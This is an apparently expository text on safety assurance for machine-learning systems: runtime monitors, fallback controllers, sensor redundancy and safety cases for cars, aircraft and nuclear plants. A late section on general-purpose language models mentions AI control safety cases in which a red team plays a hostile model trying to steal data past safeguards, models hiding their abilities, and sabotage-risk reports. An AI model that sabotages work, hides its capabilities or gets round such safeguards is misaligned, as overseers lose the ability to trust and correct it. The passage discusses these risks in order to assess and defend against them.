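The calculation is accurate only if the assumed braking rate is correct. On a wet road that allows 5 m/s², the module has to switch at 21.6 metres. If it assumes a dry road, it intervenes too late in the rain, but always assuming a wet road makes it intervene too early in dry conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that any safe switching rule is limited by the description of the recoverable region. A formula is enough for a car travelling in a straight line. For an aircraft, the computer can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the present state, although Hobbs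 and colleagues warn that the prediction may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

Such checks can make even an unverified fallback usable. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the fallback's proposals during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand. This approach relies on the checker and its model of the aircraft. In their simulations, the architecture prevented collisions even though the neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands.

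*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the network, the car loses all three when the operating system crashes.

A fallback can't help if the danger begins outside the recoverable region. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a network to steer one aircraft around another, and it succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated conflicts. They concluded that it needs a safety layer. But in most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably inevitable. In those cases, an earlier warning would have helped a safety layer more than a better manoeuvre.

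### Results from fighter jets and drones

The most successful runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors human pilots. It predicts an F-16's path over a digital map of the terrain and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 before the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

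The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. Air Combat Command reports that the tests before its introduction included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. The zero-failure formula would put the failure rate below about 0.18%, provided the test dives resembled real emergencies. The monitor doesn't depend on how the pilot makes decisions, so the same design could supervise a network that flies the aircraft.

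Auto GCAS takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 tests over five flights, trying to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The team counted all 14 as successes, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the team had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, and the system intervened rather far above the altitude floor.

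Fourteen successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%, even if the tests had been a random sample of flights. The tests show that the method can work on a full-size aircraft, but not how reliable it is. Singletary also runs a company that develops such systems.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, put real neural networks behind a filter. The networks had learned in simulation to inspect a satellite, and then controlled small drones that imitated spacecraft. The filter changed each command as little as possible while enforcing several rules. One of them limits the speed of approach $v$ at a distance $d$ from the satellite to

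$$v \le \sqrt{2ad},$$

which is the braking-distance formula rearranged. With the spacecraft's acceleration $a$ of 0.078 m/s², this allows 3.7 m/s at 90 metres. A stricter rule, meant for uncertain surroundings, limits the speed to about 0.4 m/s there. Dunlap and colleagues report that the networks and the filter coped with real disturbances.

In all these cases, the monitor had a reliable measurement of the danger. Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a terrain map, Guardrails uses the aircraft's instruments, and motion-capture cameras located the drones in the laboratory. Braking is an equally simple fallback for the camera car, but the decision module gets the pedestrian's position from the network. If the network misses the woman in low sun, the module calculates as if the road were empty and lets the car continue.

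No simple program can take over the job of recognizing pedestrians, so developers can only check the network's information indirectly. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a network guided a taxiing aircraft, and several different monitors kept the system safe despite the network's defects.

### Images unlike the training set

Conventional software can easily detect some unsuitable images. It can count the pixels that glare has turned completely white, check whether the camera has sent the same image twice, or calculate the sun's height from the time and the car's position. An assessor can trace each check to a condition in the operational design domain.

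Developers use *out-of-distribution detection* for conditions that nobody listed. It estimates how much a new input differs from the training data. One method records the network's internal activity for each training image, then measures the distance between the activity for a new image and the nearest recorded pattern. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar.

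The difficulty is in setting the threshold. Suppose the developers set it so that 95% of ordinary images pass, and that the monitor then catches 90% of the unfamiliar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar (all these figures are illustrative), the share of warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.8\%.$$

At ten images a second, the monitor would also give a false warning every two seconds on average. The developers could require several warnings in a row, but ten images of the same unusual billboard might each trigger a warning. Evaluating the monitor therefore requires its false-alarm rate and the frequency of unfamiliar images on the road, as well as its detection rate.

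The network may also get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. For example, it may detect a person in a carnival costume but miss someone in an ordinary dark coat. To learn how many missed pedestrians a monitor would catch, developers have to run it on encounters where the network failed. Testing only whether the monitor can separate street scenes from, say, pictures of furniture doesn't measure this.

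If the car responds to a warning only by switching off automatic braking, it avoids needless stops but protects the pedestrian no better than before. A car that controls its own speed can slow down instead. Slowing to 30 km/h reduces the distance needed to confirm a detection and stop from 20.7 metres to 9.1.

### Confidence that no longer fits the conditions

A network's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 should contain a person. A monitor could then ignore boxes with low scores, or signal the car to slow down when many scores are in the middle.

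Calibration holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. Suppose that 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 are right in ordinary light but only 60% in glare, and that 5% of such boxes come from images with glare. Over all conditions, the share is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 88.5\%,$$

so an overall test would find almost nothing wrong. Developers can correct the scores separately for glare, but only if they have labelled images of it and the car can detect it.

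Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), who cite this finding in *GURU*, argue that a model's confidence can't serve as an independent check because it shares the model's blind spots. Their company builds systems that separate the check from the model, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is sound. It applies especially to a pedestrian detector, which attaches its confidence scores to the boxes it draws. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, there may be no low score to reveal the error.

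Conformal prediction gives a more precise guarantee. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to calibrate warnings to test pilots on simulated flights. Suppose engineers simulate 99 flights that end in a safety violation and record the highest danger score the monitor gave in each before the violation. They set the alarm at the fifth-lowest of these scores. If the next dangerous flight is drawn in the same way, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the alarm level.

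This works with scores from any method, however badly calibrated they are. But the guarantee fails if a real aircraft behaves differently from the simulated one.

### Limits on the output

Some wrong outputs contradict physics or geometry. Suppose that a camera shows an object one metre high at a distance of one metre as 1,000 pixels tall. If the network draws a box 300 pixels tall around a pedestrian and the radar puts the object 20 metres away, the supposed person is

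$$\frac{300 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 6\ \text{metres}$$

tall. The software can reject the box. It can also keep a pedestrian in its record for a moment if the box vanishes in the middle of an open road, since people don't. Such checks catch false boxes and brief gaps, but not a person whom the network never detected.

Other checks apply to the car's behaviour. A *rule-based safety envelope* is a set of explicit limits, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, that the car must respect whatever the network proposes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, the camera car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², and the vehicle ahead could brake at 9 m/s². The minimum distance is

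$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} - \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 10\ \text{m}.$$

The terms are the distance the car covers while reacting, its braking distance and the braking distance of the vehicle ahead.

An engineer can verify this rule by hand but must choose its assumptions about other people carefully. If the car had to allow for anyone on the pavement stepping out at any moment, it could go no faster than about 20 km/h with a person five metres ahead. Designers therefore have to state which behaviour they consider reasonable to expect. The proof doesn't cover people who behave otherwise, as a child chasing a ball might.

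### What a radar adds, and how to test it

The most direct protection against a missed pedestrian is a second sensor that works differently. Suppose the camera car also has a radar, with conventional software that reports any solid object in the path without trying to recognise it. The car brakes if either the network reports a pedestrian or the radar software reports an object, so it fails to brake only if both miss the pedestrian. The requirement still allows one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters.

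If the radar check misses 5% of pedestrians independently of the camera, the network may miss 2%, because

$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001.$$

If the radar check instead misses half of the people whom the camera misses, the network may miss only 0.2%:

$$0.002 \times 0.5 = 0.001.$$

The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence then requires these numbers of encounters without a miss by the network:

| Design | Network may miss | Clean encounters needed |
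|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| With a radar check that misses half of what the camera misses | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| With a radar check that misses 5% independently | 2% | 149 |

Developers have a strong incentive to assume that the camera and radar miss people independently, because this reduces testing by 95%. Demonstrating independence is much harder. They have to show that the radar misses at most 5% *of the people the camera misses*, which takes 59 camera misses with no radar miss among them. If the camera misses 2% of people, collecting those 59 misses would take about 2,950 encounters, almost as many as testing the camera alone.

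Developers can collect camera failures faster by staging scenes in which earlier tests found that the camera fails. This gives good evidence about those scenes, but they occur in different proportions on the road. Developers can also argue from physics that low sun doesn't affect a radar, but this argument doesn't cover a child behind a parked van, whom neither sensor can detect.

Misses can be linked overall even if they are independent in any given weather. Suppose that a tenth of encounters happen in heavy rain:

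| | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 11% | 23% | 2.53% |
| **All encounters** | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.28% |

The overall rates are still 2% and 5%, as in the favourable case, but the car misses almost three times as many people as the requirement allows. Nine-tenths of these joint misses happen in the rain. The analyst has to look for the shared cause, as with the pumps and the dirty water.

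Two cameras running the same network would be a poor substitute for a radar, because both would share the network's mistakes. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the established defence against such shared faults is to use different designs. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators and operators reached a similar view in an exercise on AI for plant monitoring. They wanted several different barriers for high-stakes uses. These could include rule-based or physical models that corroborate the AI's output.

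### Needless braking

A second sensor that can trigger the brakes also adds its own false alarms. If the camera and the radar check each cause one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the car makes about two, twice the number the developers were willing to accept. They could require both to agree before the car brakes, which would remove most of the false alarms. But then the car would fail to brake whenever either missed, which in the independent case is

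$$0.02 + 0.05 - 0.001 = 6.9\%$$

of encounters, 69 times the limit. A compromise is to brake gently on one report and fully on two, at the cost of longer stopping distances when only one sensor detects the person.

A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, and it can also lead people to turn the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

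The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because reopening needlessly is only a small inconvenience. Emergency braking is more like Auto GCAS. If one driver in ten switched it off after a few needless stops, the car would fail to brake in at least 10% of the fleet's encounters, a hundred times the limit, however good the network and the radar were.

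Waiting until the last moment, as Auto GCAS does, works less well for the camera car. It works for the aircraft because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft has a map of it. A pedestrian may turn back at the kerb or start to run, and the car uses up stopping distance while it waits for more images to show which is happening.

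## Building the safety case and deciding on approval

The camera car's developers now have a hazard analysis, test results, a proof about the braking software and measurements of how well the monitors work. An assessor has to use this evidence to decide whether the car may go on sale. In the safety case, the developers explain why each piece of evidence matters to that decision and what would follow if it were wrong.

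### From claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters". *Evidence* establishes facts, as a test log does. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Many engineers draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also has symbols for *context* (the conditions in which a claim is meant to hold) and *strategy* (how the author divides a claim into smaller ones). Context matters because the claim about pedestrians may be true for one version of the network on dry roads and false for the next version in rain.

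The diagram doesn't make the reasoning sound. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram afterwards to document decisions they have already made. Chen and colleagues prefer *Assurance 2.0*, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that allows only five kinds of step in an argument. A *side claim* states what else must be true for a step to work. The camera car's argument uses all five:

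| Kind of step | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion (make a vague claim specific) | "Acceptably safe" becomes "at most one missed braking in 10 million hours" | Society tolerates that rate |
| Calculation | With one encounter in 10,000 hours, the network may miss one person in 1,000 | Encounters are that rare, and no other failure uses up the allowance |
| Decomposition | "The car brakes in time" becomes "the network reports the person in time" and "the car stops once it has the report" | The car has no other way to fail |
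| Substitution | A claim about the network on the car's chip becomes a claim about the laboratory version | The conversion to the chip didn't change any result that matters |
| Evidence incorporation | 2,995 encounters without a miss support the claim about the network | The encounters resemble those on the road |

A *defeater* is a doubt that would invalidate the argument if it were correct. It may concern a claim, the evidence or the reasoning that connects them. The developers must record each defeater in the case, then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to continue until no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

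### Attacking the camera car's argument

Suppose that the developers claim that *within its operational design domain, the car fails to brake for a person at most once in 10 million hours*. The context is the ODD, one numbered version of the network and the assumed rate of encounters. Their strategy is to follow the chain from the person in the road to the brakes:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
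|---|---|---|
| The network reports a person at least 20.7 metres away in 999 of 1,000 encounters | 2,995 staged encounters without a miss | The staged encounters differ from real ones |
| The car stops whenever it has a report in time | A proof about the braking software, and track tests | The proof assumes a dry road |
| The car recognises when it has left the ODD | Tests of the checks for glare and snow | The car meets a condition that nobody listed |
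| The camera, chip and brakes rarely fail | A fault tree with measured failure rates | One cause disables several parts |

An assessor can refute this version without reading the test logs, because the limit of one miss in 1,000 leaves no room for camera or brake failures. If half of the tolerable rate is reserved for those failures, the limit drops to one miss in 2,000, and the test then needs 5,990 encounters without a miss.

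The weakest link is the side claim that the staged encounters resemble real ones. Suppose that 5% of real encounters happen at dusk, but only 50 of the 2,995 staged ones did, because the test track closes early. Suppose also that the network misses 3% of people at dusk and nobody at other times (all these figures are illustrative). Its miss rate on the road is then 0.15%, which breaks even the original limit of 0.1%. The probability that it passes the test anyway is

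$$0.97^{50} \approx 22\%,$$

although the test was supposed to let such a network through less than 5% of the time. With about 150 encounters at dusk, as the road proportion requires, the probability would be about 1%. The developers can fix this particular mismatch, but the assessor can raise the same doubt about clothing, road surfaces or anything else that nobody counted.

Small doubts also add up. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all four are true is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Chen and colleagues list measuring confidence among the problems Assurance 2.0 has not solved.

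### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which helps teams new to safety cases for neural networks decide which claims to include. It divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each, a template for part of the safety case with blanks for the developers to fill in.

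Borg, Henriksson and colleagues followed all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), and published both the software and the safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision with an object ahead within four seconds, SMIRK brakes only if one neural network detects a pedestrian in the camera image and a second classifies the image as similar to the training data.

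| AMLAS stage | What the developers must show | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model, and in what surroundings | A requirement to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and a deliberately simple ODD |
| 2. Requirements | That the model's own requirements capture those of the system | Numerical limits, such as at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres |
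| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Simulated images, which the simulator labels automatically |
| 4. Learning | That the team had reasons for its choices in training, and that the model passes internal tests | A record of how the team trained YOLOv5, a standard object detector |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data its developers haven't used | Results on separate images, overall and for groups such as children |
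| 6. Deployment | That the model works inside the system, and that the system copes with its errors | Braking scenarios in the simulator, including the check for unfamiliar images |

The 7% limit applies to single images, so it is less lax than it looks beside the camera car's 0.1%. SMIRK's developers also require that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian in at most one image. They adapted these figures from earlier research on pedestrian detection at crossings rather than deriving them from a tolerable accident rate. So even if the safety case shows that the network meets these figures, it may not show that a car using the network is safe enough.

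Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They limited the ODD to a very simple road scene, and they don't intend SMIRK for real cars. They found simulated images particularly weak as negative examples (images of things that aren't pedestrians). A simulator contains only the objects somebody modelled, whereas a real street has many oddly shaped things that a network could mistake for a person. They also left open which part of the image to give the second network. That choice affects safety because the second network can prevent needless braking for a strange object but can also stop SMIRK from braking for a strangely dressed person.

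Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS requires evidence that is laborious to produce, offers few tools for producing it and deals mainly with the period before release. The focus on the period before release matters less for a static network like SMIRK's than for one that keeps learning, but in both cases somebody has to revise the safety argument when the roads change.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

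Carmakers have had their own guidance since December 2024, when ISO issued *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, and ISO 21448 to cover AI systems that work as built but not well enough. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but doesn't need to perceive its surroundings.

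The specification sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project writes for itself, but no pass mark. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The specification discusses how to state the context, which categories of evidence to use, how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. One annex contains an example argument, and another reviews the gaps that machine learning creates in ISO 26262, a task that Salay and colleagues began in 2017.

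For the camera car, the most useful additions concern the data and the time after sale. The new specification includes a safety analysis of the dataset, in which engineers ask how errors in the images could lead to harm. ISO 26262 has no equivalent. The specification also treats datasets as products with their own life cycle, from requirements through design and verification to maintenance. For the time after sale, it includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, data collection from cars in use, and a process for revalidating and reapproving a retrained model before release. A manufacturer that follows it therefore has to keep the safety case up to date after the first sale.

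The specification doesn't cover hazard analysis, because vehicle engineers already do it under the other two standards. It also doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it with equal care and accept quite different miss rates. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in April 2020, gives developers similar freedom. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but sets no particular test or limit.

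ISO has listed the specification as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. Its record marks two preliminary projects as abandoned, so the revision has restarted at least once. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full International Standard in place of those projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that apply to any technology. Later parts could then add requirements specific to machine learning. DIN, the German standards institute, lists two companion reports begun in June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could reduce the differences between manufacturers if it leads them to measure the same things. Registration is an early stage, so carmakers will have to work with the 2024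 edition for some time.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities decide on approval before an aircraft enters service, so the applicant must know in advance which evidence they will accept. In the United States, the FAA settles this case by case, as it did for Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, the small network that recommends altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a *means of compliance*, which states what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper.

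The agreement on the evidence covers one network whose failure would have minor effects, at level D on a scale where A is the most demanding. It is not a general finding that neural networks are safe to fly. Collins and the FAA chose this function so they could work out the new kinds of evidence with little risk to anyone. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

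EASA instead wrote general guidance first. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its position that it will initially accept only applications in which no machine-learning component has level A or B. Training must also be supervised and finished before the system enters service. EASA uses a second scale for how work is divided between the system and people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention. A Level 1 system can still receive a strict grade on the first scale, since its advice to a pilot could cause a crash.

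A detector like the camera car's would be a poor candidate for use in an aircraft. A missed detection could kill someone, which suggests level A or B, and the system would act before anyone could check its decision.

None of the European documents that are meant to settle these questions was final by early October 2026:

| Document | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine learning in aviation, for levels C and D only | Draft |
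| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA's technical guidance, extended to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Issued for a ten-week consultation on 3 June 2026 |

The industry standard is behind schedule. When its committee consulted the public in August and September 2025, it aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on its use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027. EASA had wanted the standard in time to support its own rules.

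Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA has yet to respond to the comments on its proposed specifications. After the specifications, it will issue a second proposal with requirements for each field of aviation. This order makes sense because an air traffic controller and a pilot have different amounts of time to notice a mistake. But it means an applicant in 2026 still has to negotiate the details with the authority.

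No agreed guidance yet exists for levels A and B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 American project, acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify functions at these levels with confidence.

### Judge the process or the model?

ED-324 calls for developers to establish trust mainly through learning assurance, the planned control of data, training and verification. The FAA is concerned that this puts too much weight on the process, and would rather measure its six characteristics on the model installed in the aircraft.

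The argument for a controlled process starts from the limits of testing. In presenting the draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE describe such a process as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. They also limit the possible damage by excluding functions above level C, where a failure would have worse results, however good the developer's process is.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the level. For large aircraft, regulators expect failures with "major" effects, which correspond to level C, to occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. They don't set such rates for software itself, but suppose that an applicant had to demonstrate this rate by testing. The zero-failure formula gives

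$$\frac{3}{10^{-5}} = 300{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

without a failure, which a large simulation or a trial fleet might manage. Level B corresponds to about one failure in 10 million hours and level A to one in a billion, so the same test would take 30 million or 3 billion hours. Evaluation of the finished model can carry much of the argument at levels C and D, but at A and B the applicant needs some other reason for confidence.

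Process evidence could supply that reason only if good processes reliably produced good networks. It could then justify the prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method uses to shorten testing. But ED-324 has no track record to support such confidence, because it hasn't been published yet. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, even a perfect record over ten projects would add little.

The draft itself also supports the FAA's position. A perfect training record can't rule out a mistake made after training, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can't verify item by item whether the installed network behaves like the trained one. They have to assess it after integrating it into the whole system or its software.

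The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors, and an assessor checking the FAA's sixth characteristic, data completeness, has to look at how the team collected its data. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose that the camera car's network passes 2,995 encounters, but the developers have lost the record of which images they used for training. The network would fail a strict process standard. An assessor who looks only at the model might pass it, which would be a mistake if some of those encounters had been in the training set. If instead the records were perfect but the network missed five of the 2,995 encounters, it should fail however good the process was.

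### The nuclear regulators' two legs

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, requires both. Its long-standing principles for computer-based safety systems require a case with two legs. *Production excellence* means that the developers followed good practice throughout and made up for any shortcomings. *Independent confidence-building* means that people outside the development team examine and test the finished product. A strong result on one leg doesn't cancel a weak result on the other.

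For the camera car, the first leg would contain the labelling guide, the data records and the training log. The second would contain encounters that a separate team collected and the developers have never seen. Collecting them is expensive, but it addresses the lost training record, since the new images can't have leaked into the training set.

ONR sets goals and leaves the methods to the operator, who has to write a safety case and reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable. This makes it possible to approve a neural network, because ONR does not require structural coverage, which is meaningless for a network. But if a simple trip circuit can do the job, the operator will find it difficult to justify using a network instead.

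The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators reach a similar conclusion in their 2024 paper. They base the care an application needs on the consequences of its failure and on how autonomously it acts. They advise designers to assume that the AI component can fail and to design the rest of the plant accordingly. A network that schedules pump maintenance could therefore be accepted fairly soon, while one that decides whether to shut down the reactor would be subject to the preference for deterministic analysis that ONR stated at the British trial.

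The nuclear approach relies less than aviation's on grading the network and more on keeping it out of roles that would require a high grade. Nuclear engineers can do this because a reactor protection system compares measured quantities with limits, and conventional logic does that well. Carmakers do not have this option for recognising pedestrians.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Lee and colleagues identify several reasons why the classical safety case doesn't transfer to general-purpose language models. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which has one task, a general-purpose model has no complete list of tasks, and its developers learn what it can do by testing it after training. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. A company may also build its product on someone else's model, which the owner can change without notice, so the version in the safety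 case may no longer exist.

In an *inability* argument, one of several kinds that researchers have tried, developers claim that the model can't do a certain kind of harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Lee and colleagues describe a template by Goemans and colleagues for this kind of case. Failed attempts are weak evidence of inability. If testers try 300 times and the model fails each time, they can claim with 95% confidence that it succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts. But at a 1% success rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers may also use better prompts or tools than the testers did, in which case the 1% limit doesn't apply.

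In a *control* argument, the developers accept that the model might be both capable and hostile, and claim that their safeguards would stop it. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument, using a scenario that Mylius later analysed with STPA. A human red team plays the model and tries to steal data without being stopped by the safeguards. The developers then argue that the real model would do no better than the red team, and that the safeguards in use match those in the test. The first claim is the weaker one, because the developers have measured only the red team's performance, and the model may be hiding its ability.

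A *marginal risk* argument compares the model with what people already use. Lee and colleagues apply their templates to a system that evaluates tenders for a government, where human evaluators are the natural comparison. They recognise that many of the existing systems used as baselines were never certified, so a model that is no worse than its baseline may still be bad. An unfair tender does real harm, but the agency can review it and run the tender again. The argument would be much harder to accept for irreversible harm, which shows how far the field still has to go.

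In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would sabotage people's work. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and the evaluation organisation METR reviewed the reasoning. An externally reviewed report on real models is a clear advance on a sketch of a hypothetical case. But Anthropic itself chose the question, the evidence and the standard of acceptable risk, which an aircraft maker isn't allowed to do.

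Lee and colleagues propose software to build safety cases, an outside body to validate them and a public registry to store them. These would make arguments easier to compare and update. But the developers of a general-purpose model would still lack a defined set of encounters to sample from and a failure rate derived from a tolerable amount of harm, both of which the camera car's developers have. Without these, an assessor can use a safety case for such a model to find bad arguments, but has little basis for saying that the risk is low enough.

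### An argument by people who want it to succeed

A system's developers normally write its safety case, and they want approval. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, has long criticised safety cases for this reason. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, whereas a hazard analyst looks for ways it could do harm.

The best-known example of this criticism is the loss of a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer had handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.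 Anyone who read the whole document could have seen this, but the customer had come to regard the safety case as paperwork.

Assurance 2.0 is partly a response to such failures. Its users have to look for defeaters and write them down, so an assessor can see which doubts the developers considered and how they answered them. An empty list is a warning sign. For the camera car, the developers would record "the staged encounters differ from real ones" next to the test result, and they would have to address it before the claim could count as supported.

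This helps with doubts that somebody has raised, but it can't make people who believe in their system think of the damaging ones, and a team can fill the list with defeaters that are easy to refute. Chen and colleagues favour the method but count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its weaknesses. They propose a checklist that divides the work into requirements, testing and the time after release, and covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in each phase. One of them works for Wayve, which develops self-driving software, so the proposal has at least had input from practice. A checklist will show when a heading has been left empty, but not when an entry is incomplete, for example when dusk is missing under "environment".

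Independent review addresses the bias more directly. A manufacturer could pay a second team for each defeater that the developers can't refute, and keep that team out of the decision to sell. It could also measure how good its reviewers are by planting flaws in a copy of the camera car's safety case, such as a wrong denominator or a test from an old version of the network. If the reviewers find six of ten planted flaws, they have probably missed a similar share of the real ones, or more, since real flaws come from mistakes that the whole team found plausible.
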